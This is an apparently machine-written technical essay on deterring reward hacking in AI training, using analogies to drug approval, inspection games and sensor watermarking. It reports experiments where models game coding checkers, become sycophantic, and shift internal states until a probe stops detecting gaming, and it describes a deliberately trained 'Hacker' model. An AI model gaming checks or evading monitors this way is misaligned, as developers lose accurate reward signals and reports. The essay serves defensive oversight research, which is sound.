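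The worst case matters because the regulator doesn't know how many companies might bluff. If bluffing is profitable, enough ineffective drugs can make the system do more harm than good. If it isn't, companies with ineffective drugs stay away, however many there are. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) instead considers a regulator who chooses the level that minimizes a combination of both kinds of error, accounting for which companies will take part.

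A level stricter than *C*/*R* also approves fewer effective drugs. In another example from Bates and colleagues, trial results have a standard deviation of 1 and an effective drug raises the average by 1. If approval is worth five times the cost of the trial, a 20% level is enough to deter bluffing and approves 56% of effective drugs. A 5% level approves only 26% and deters no additional bluffers.

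They also applied the rule to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total. The table gives the average profit from submitting a drug known to be ineffective.

| Evidence required | Chance of approval | If approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
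| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | $450 million |
| Either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

These figures show how a standard that is safe for most drugs can fail for the most profitable ones. They are not estimates of what companies do, since regulators use judgement as well as formulas.

### When the stakes are only partly known

The payoffs in the formula are hard to measure. Bates and colleagues cite a median direct cost of about $20 million for a Phase III trial, with tenfold variation in either direction, and another estimate averaging $255 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, these costs give significance levels of 2% and about 25%. They chose $50 million because a company that means to bluff would prefer a small, cheap trial. The cautious choice is therefore the lowest plausible cost and the highest plausible profit,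 even though this makes the test stricter for honest companies.

Companies also respond differently to risk. If they dislike it, a level that makes bluffing unprofitable on average still deters bluffing, but it may also deter some companies with effective drugs. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies these differences and points out that the share of approvals that are mistaken depends on the agents' incentives as well as on the test.

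The regulator can avoid guessing what approval is worth by capping profit according to the strength of the evidence. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that under an ordinary test, only the size of the market limits what a company bluffing with an ineffective drug can earn. An e-value is a score for evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the drug is ineffective. If the regulator caps profit at the cost of the trial times the e-value, a bluffer will on average get back no more than that cost.

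In the example with normally distributed results, one possible e-value is *e*^(*Z* − ½), where *Z* is the trial result. A result of 0 allows a profit of 0.6*C*, a result of 2 allows 4.5*C*, and a result of 3 allows 12.2*C*. An ineffective drug earns exactly *C* on average, and an effective one earns 2.7*C*. Bates and colleagues show that if the company may choose among all such schemes, and its profit can't exceed *R*, its best choice is one that pays *R* if a likelihood ratio test at level *C*/*R* succeeds and nothing otherwise. This is the usual test, except that the money at stake determines its error rate.

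*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) emphasizes that the company has to accept the cost and the reward rule before it generates any data. If it could choose afterwards, it would pick the scheme that paid most for the result it already had.

Model mismatch weakens the protection. If the trial's design biases every result upward by 0.2, an ineffective drug earns 1.22*C* in the example above, so bluffing brings a 22% profit. If ten such trials are run in a row and their e-values are multiplied, the average payoff is 7.4 times the initial stake. The designer has to define an ineffective drug broadly enough to include this bias, just as a threshold has to allow for mismatch.

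For an AI agent, *C* might be the price of the computing time for one submission. If a submission costs $2 and a pass is worth $50, the miss rate should be at most 4%. If a gamed submission costs 10 cents, the limit falls to 0.2%. If resubmissions are free, no miss rate above zero satisfies the rule.

A model in training isn't charged for computing time, but each gamed answer replaces an honest attempt that might have succeeded. Gaming therefore gives up the average honest reward, which is *s*(1 − *a*)*R* if an alarm cancels the reward. Dividing by *R* gives the same limit on the miss rate as before, *s*(1 − *a*). Developers know *R* and *P* exactly because they set them. They know less about the solve rate on each problem and the detection rate for gaming that hasn't appeared yet.

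### Checking only some of the work

A thorough audit may take too many resources to perform on every answer. An inspection game models an inspector who can check only some of the work and a party who decides whether to break the rules. If the inspector checks a fixed and predictable part, the party can safely cheat on the rest. Random selection removes that option, which is one reason the IAEA sends inspectors to fuel plants on random dates.

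If the checker examines a random fraction *q* of answers and imposes penalties only on those it flags, the deterrence condition becomes

*q* × *P* × J > *R*(1 − *s*)

With a J of 0.8 and a solve rate of 35%, a penalty of twice the pass reward requires checking 41% of answers. A penalty of five times the pass reward reduces this to 16%. Honest agents lose the same amount on average in both cases, because the larger penalty is applied less often.

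Deterrence also depends on whether the inspector will keep checking. Suppose an audit costs 1 unit, catches 90% of gamed reports, and saves 20 units for each one caught. Audits are worth their cost only if more than 5.6% of reports are gamed. If gaming falls below that level, an inspector who decides day by day will stop auditing, and gaming will return. In equilibrium, about 5.6% of reports remain gamed. A heavier penalty reduces the number of audits needed but not the amount of gaming. An inspector who can commit in advance to an audit rate just high enough to make gaming unprofitable does better, even though nearly all the audits will find nothing.

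Choosing the threshold at random, which made the worst case larger in the earlier example with two sensors, doesn't help here either. In the score example without mismatch, a checker that uses a threshold of 2.09 half the time and 2.93 the other half has an average false-alarm rate of 1%, the same as with a fixed threshold of 2.33. But the agent's best average gain rises from 1.27 points to 1.36. Noise already prevents the agent from knowing whether an inflated report will pass, so randomizing the threshold only gives the agent a more lenient threshold half the time. It also can't remove the margin that mismatch creates.

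### How large can the penalty be?

Raising the penalty to make up for a poor checker also raises it for honest work that gets flagged. If the checker flags honest attempts often enough, a worthless answer that never triggers an alarm can earn more than a real attempt. To prevent this, *sR* − *aP* must be greater than zero, so the penalty *P* must be less than *sR*/*a*. This second condition also follows from the arithmetic rather than from the experiments.

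For the coding checkers, with their error rates before training and a solve rate of 35%, the two conditions give these limits:

| Checker | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Smallest penalty that deters gaming | Largest penalty that keeps honest work worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, high threshold | 0.8% | 13% | 5.3*R* | 44*R* |
| Probe, standard threshold | 9.6% | 51% | 1.6*R* | 3.6*R* |
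| Probe, low threshold | 39.7% | 88% | 1.3*R* | 0.9*R* |
| Judge | 3.5% | 67% | 1.0*R* | 10*R* |

The low threshold has the highest J of the three probe settings, but no penalty satisfies both conditions at that setting. At the high threshold, the standard penalty is far too small, which fits the finding that small penalties and high thresholds didn't reduce gaming at all. Even with a penalty of more than five times the pass reward, which looks safe in theory, the checker would still miss 87% of gamed answers, and training would reinforce them all.

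The runs that collapsed into worthless answers fit the second condition. Honest attempts averaged about a third of the reward for a correct solution, less than the average penalty, so a worthless answer that avoided the penalty received more reward. According to Wong and colleagues, the collapse begins when most answers in a group have a negative reward. The few worthless answers that escape the penalty then score above the group's average, and training makes them more common.

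In *Steering RL Training*, a judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of gamed answers but was right only about half the time overall. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection against gaming, but the model learned much less about solving the problems.

A model may also respond to a penalty in ways that neither condition covers. In the run where a low-threshold probe prevented gaming, the model's internal states changed until the probe stopped flagging honest answers, and the probe lost much of its ability to detect gaming. Calculating the penalty from error rates measured before training doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to measure those rates again during training.

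Some penalty satisfies both conditions only if

*a* < *s* × *d*

The false-alarm rate must therefore be lower than the detection rate multiplied by the solve rate. The judge's detection rate was 67%, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 23% on problems the model solves 35% of the time, but only 3.4% on problems it solves 5% of the time. Its actual false-alarm rate was 3.5%, so no penalty is suitable on the harder problems, even with this judge. On problems the model never solves, any false alarms break the condition, and the developer does better to leave those problems out of training.

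## What narrows the margin without more false alarms?

On problems that the model rarely solves, the judge in the last example flagged so much honest work that no penalty was suitable. A higher threshold would reduce those false alarms but let more gaming through. To reduce both errors, the designer has to give the checker new information. Using a stronger judge is one way to do this, and it helped in the coding experiments. Most other ways involve checking a small part of the work much more thoroughly.

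### Auditing a random sample of accepted work

An audit determines whether a response is correct, using a method too slow or expensive to apply to every response, such as having a programmer read the code. To find misses, someone has to audit responses that the checker accepted.

If a share *q* of the accepted responses is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *n* = 300 and *q* = 1%, this is 4.9%. An audit of 300 that finds no errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of accepted responses are wrong. One error raises the limit to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses without an error.

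The miss rate can be higher than *q* because it is a share of the wrong responses, not of the accepted ones. If the checker accepts half of all responses and everything it rejects is wrong, a *q* of 1% means a miss rate of about 1%. If it accepts 90%, the same *q* means a miss rate of 8%, because far fewer responses are wrong. The limit holds only if auditors recognize every error they see. If they recognize only 70%, a limit of 1% rises to 1.4%.

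The sample must come from the model's current output. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that a language model gamed 3.8% of coding tasks before reinforcement learning and 56.9% after it. An audit before training would have greatly underestimated the later rate. A developer who audits at ten points during training, and wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold, needs about 530 responses each time.

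### Using audits to correct the training

Moya and colleagues, who proved that accepted errors can't be detected from the training record alone, also use audits to steer the training. Their projected audit correction uses two directions of change in the model's parameters. Ordinary training follows the direction *g*, which raises the checker's acceptance rate fastest and can be calculated from the checker's verdicts alone. The direction *h* raises the probability of accepted errors fastest, and calculating it requires audits.

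To estimate *h*, the developer audits a random sample of the accepted responses. For each error found, the software calculates the direction that would make the model more likely to repeat it and divides this by the response's chance of being audited. It then averages over the whole batch, counting all other responses as zero. If the chance of an audit is 25%, each error found counts four times, which on average makes up for the unaudited errors.

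The simplest correction subtracts a multiple λ of *h* from the training direction. With λ = 1 and an exact *h*, the result is the direction that raises correctness fastest, as if the checker made no errors. A larger λ suppresses errors harder, but it can also make correct responses rarer, because both depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of *h* that points along *g*:

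*h*⊥ = *h* − (*h* · *g* / |*g*|²) *g*

Training then follows *g* − λ*h*⊥. Because *h*⊥ is at right angles to *g*, subtracting it doesn't change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. If the checker never rejects a correct response, every accepted response is either correct or an accepted error, so whatever the correction takes from the errors it adds to the correct responses. Accepted errors become rarer and correct responses more common when

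λ|*h*⊥|² > *h* · *g*

The left-hand side is the rate at which the correction makes accepted errors less common, and the right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training makes them more common.

The earlier model with three possible responses starts with 5% correct responses and 10% accepted errors. In that model, accepted errors become rarer immediately only if λ exceeds about 8.5, but their share of accepted responses shrinks for any λ above 0.66. With λ = 1, that share keeps falling and nearly every response is correct by the end of training. Without the correction, accepted errors made up 97% of responses by the end.

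Moya and colleagues tested the correction on contextual bandits, simplified learning problems in which a program picks one response from a fixed list for each prompt. When the program was a neural network, both ordinary training and a penalty calculated only from the checker's reward made accepted errors more common. Subtracting *h* without the projection initially reduced correct responses along with the errors. The projected correction reduced errors and increased correct responses.

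They also applied it to the digit-replacement task, where ordinary training had left only 2.2% of the answers correct. On test prompts, 97.2% of answers were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% were correct when a quarter were audited.

The gains are large, but the task suits the method. A program can check every digit, so the audits were exact. The accepted errors were also similar, so a direction estimated from a quarter of them probably covered the rest. If errors varied as much as the bugs in MBPP did, a small sample would give a noisier estimate of *h*, and a correction from a single batch can point the wrong way.

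The main drawback is the number of labels required. If each training step has 1,000 responses and the checker accepts half, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses takes about 125 labels per step, or 125,000 over 1,000 steps. A slow program can practically supply that many, but human experts rarely can. The correction also doesn't remove errors that the auditors fail to recognize or errors in work they never sample. If the checker also raises false alarms, total correctness may still fall.

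### A second look at flagged work

Audits of accepted work find misses. A second check on flagged work finds false alarms, which lets the designer make the first check stricter.

In the score example without mismatch, a single rerun needs a threshold of 2.33 points for a 1% false-alarm rate. The threshold could instead be 1.28, which flags 10% of honest reports, with a second rerun at the same threshold for every flagged report. If the noise comes from the reruns and is independent, only 1% of honest reports fail both. A score inflated by 3 points fails both 92% of the time, compared with 75% for a single rerun at 2.33. Honest reports need 1.1 reruns on average.

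A second check can narrow the margin only if its sources of error differ from those of the first. If both checks are reruns on the same test items, they have the same mismatch, and both thresholds need the full allowance for it. A rerun on new items, or an inspection of how the agent got its result, can reduce that allowance.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested appeals in mathematics. Their first checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one using fixed rules. Such checkers accept few wrong answers but reject correct ones written in an unexpected form. In one training set they cite, more than 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. The researchers sent a random 10% of rejected answers to a small judge model, which could overturn the rejection.

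The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training with each source of reward.

| Model | Rules only | Judge only | Rules with appeals | Appeals with adjusted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

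Appeals alone lowered accuracy for three of the four models, probably because the judge also overturned correct rejections. Suppose the rules and the judge had the error rates given earlier for MATH-500, and the judge's rates stayed the same when it reviewed every rejected answer. False alarms would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%, but misses would rise from zero to 33.6%, lowering J from 0.90 to 0.65. Appeals would raise J only if the judge accepted fewer than 8.7% of wrong answers.

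The last column also uses the appeals to estimate the false-alarm rate *a*. Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 answers, 60 of the 600 rejected answers go to the judge, and the judge overturns 12 of those rejections. That suggests 120 false alarms in all, so *a* is about 120/(400 + 120), or 23%. Training then gives each accepted answer a weight of *a* and each rejected answer a weight of *a* − 1. If the estimate is right, correct answers have an average weight of zero and wrong answers an average of −J, so training pushes the model away from wrong answers.

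This version did best on all four models, but the reason is unclear. The weights differ from the original rewards of 1 and 0 only by a constant, which on average doesn't affect the training direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and say the constant matters because of practical features of the algorithm, such as its limits on the size of each update. The adjusted version also omits the usual division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison changes two things.

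Appeals required only about 8,000 calls to the judge in a whole training run of the smallest Qwen model. They can't catch a wrong answer that the first checker accepts, and they give a rejected wrong answer a second chance to pass. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which superficial wording led judges to accept 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers. Before relying on appeals to tighten the first threshold, a designer should therefore measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers that the first checker rejected.

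### Removing known sources of mismatch

The threshold needs no allowance for mismatch that the checker can cancel. Suppose a change in air temperature shifts one sensor's residual by an unknown amount *w* and another's by 2*w*, and a falsification affects only the first. Subtracting half of the second residual from the first leaves the falsification and some noise, however large *w* is. Control engineers call this disturbance decoupling.

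If *w* can be up to 2 units in either direction and each sensor has noise of 1 unit, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 4.33 to 2.60. The smallest falsification with a guaranteed 90% chance of detection falls from 7.6 to 4.0. The designer only needs to know the ratio of the two effects. If the true ratio is 2.2, the subtraction leaves at most 0.2 units of mismatch.

The method needs more independent measurements than there are disturbances. The jet engine in the first example had seven sensors and ten health parameters that change with wear, so in general no combination of its residuals cancels the effects of all ten. Combining sensors also adds noise, and it cancels any falsification that shifts both sensors in the same 1:2 ratio as temperature does.

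For reported scores, the equivalent is to run reference programs under the same conditions. Suppose the held-out items may be up to 2 points harder or easier than the development data, for any program. The checker can measure the gap between development and held-out scores for four programs known to be honest, then subtract the average gap from the agent's residual. If each gap has noise of 1 point, the threshold is again 2.60 instead of 4.33. Programs also differ in how well they carry over to new data, and allowing half a point for this raises the threshold to 3.10.

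The reference programs have to be comparable to the agent's. A program that nobody tuned on the development data lacks the gap that tuning produces, so subtracting its gap would leave an honest agent with a large residual. Someone therefore has to produce the reference programs with the same data, time and tools, which is the main burden of this method. Using another copy of the agent takes less work, but the copy may game the task in the same way, and the subtraction would then hide the inflation in both. Like other reruns, reference runs also miss gains from forbidden information when those gains hold up on new data.

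### Secret signals and known answers

Disturbance decoupling does not help detect an opponent who replaces a sensor's signal with a recording of normal operation, because the recording produces normal residuals. Mo and Sinopoli proposed physical watermarking for this case, in which the controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. A recording can then be detected because it contains the machine's response to an old signal instead of the current one.

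Suppose the watermark moves each reading by an amount with the same standard deviation as the noise, σ, and each value is independent. The checker knows the current watermark and subtracts its effect, so the residuals from live readings still have variance σ². A recording contains the response to an old watermark, and the checker subtracts a response to the current one that isn't there. Each of these adds σ² to the noise variance, so the residuals have variance 3σ². At a 1% false-alarm rate, a test of the variance detects the recording 14% of the time from one reading and 90% of the time from 20. Without the watermark, it would detect the recording 1% of the time, however many readings it used.

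Watermarking makes the machine run less smoothly, and a weaker watermark takes longer to reveal a recording. An opponent who can read the commands can also calculate the right response. More importantly for the margin, watermarking doesn't help detect a constant offset added to a genuine reading. The reading still contains the correct response, so the offset raises an alarm only if it exceeds the ordinary threshold.

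The counterpart for an AI agent is to mix its ordinary work with tasks whose correct answers the checker secretly knows. The checker doesn't have to predict what an honest agent would report, so it can set the threshold without allowing for a mismatched model. If an agent falsifies 10% of its answers and can't recognize the known tasks, there is a 96% chance that it will falsify at least one answer in 30 of them. For an agent that falsifies 1%, a similar chance requires about 300 known tasks, the same number as in the audit.

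Known-answer tasks use up the agent's time on work nobody needs, and the designer has to replace them if training or repeated use reveals the answers. They also have to resemble the agent's other work. Huang and colleagues found gaming about ten times as often on open-ended research as on tasks with a specific product. Secret answers are much easier to prepare for tasks with a specific product, so the gaming rate on known-answer tasks could greatly understate the rate elsewhere. A correct answer also doesn't show that the agent used a permitted method.

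### Training the checker against an adversary

A checker's designer can also look for the checker's weaknesses before the model in training finds them. Beigi and colleagues do this for a reward model, a network that scores responses according to what people are likely to prefer. They train two more networks against it. The "Hacker" is a language model trained to get high scores while avoiding detection. The "Auditor" is a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal states to estimate the probability that a response is genuine.

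The Auditor learns from responses that people preferred and from suspicious responses by the Hacker. A response is suspicious if it scores higher than the preferred one but the reward model's internal states don't differ between the two in the way they differ between rejected and preferred responses. With the full method, gaming in the final coding model was 18.4%, compared with 39.6% when the researchers chose the Hacker's responses at random.

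Training alternates between the two networks. At first the Auditor is updated once for every five Hacker updates, and later only when the Hacker is succeeding. Training also replays up to 1,000 stored responses that the Auditor had trouble detecting, so that it can still detect old forms of gaming.

After this contest, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new model. They multiply each reward by the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine, squared for two of the tasks and cubed for coding. On test responses with high rewards, the average probability was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for gamed ones. Squaring these gives 0.79 and 0.04, so a typical gamed response loses nearly all its reward.

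These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | No Auditor | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's output | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

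The Auditor had little effect on performance. The share of coding problems solved rose from 37.1% to 38.4%, and the helpfulness score in the sycophancy task fell from 79.2 to 78.6. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's output also helped, but less. Even with the Auditor, the model gamed coding tasks nearly five times as often as it did before reinforcement learning.

The Auditor's accuracy is harder to judge because the reported figures conflict. Beigi and colleagues give AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84 and false-alarm and miss rates of 4% to 9%. Error rates that low would imply a higher AUC, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same test responses. Genuine responses also lose about a fifth of their reward on average. Raising the power reduces gaming further, but eventually suppresses too many genuine responses.

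The Auditor may stay effective longer than the probes described earlier because it reads a separate, frozen reward model. The model in training can change the Auditor's input only by writing different text.

An Auditor is much less effective against kinds of gaming that its Hacker did not produce during training. Beigi and colleagues found that an Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced gaming in coding from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on coding reduced it to 19.6%. They acknowledge that the method may also miss flaws in the preference data, because the Auditor treats the responses people preferred as genuine.

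The whole process took about 72 hours on eight graphics processors. It also produces a model trained to game its reward, and the gaming can spread to other kinds of task. A Hacker trained only on coding gave sycophantic answers 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, so a developer has to keep it separate from any model meant for use. The Auditor reads a reward model's internal states, so a developer who trains on test results, without a reward model, would need another source of internal states.
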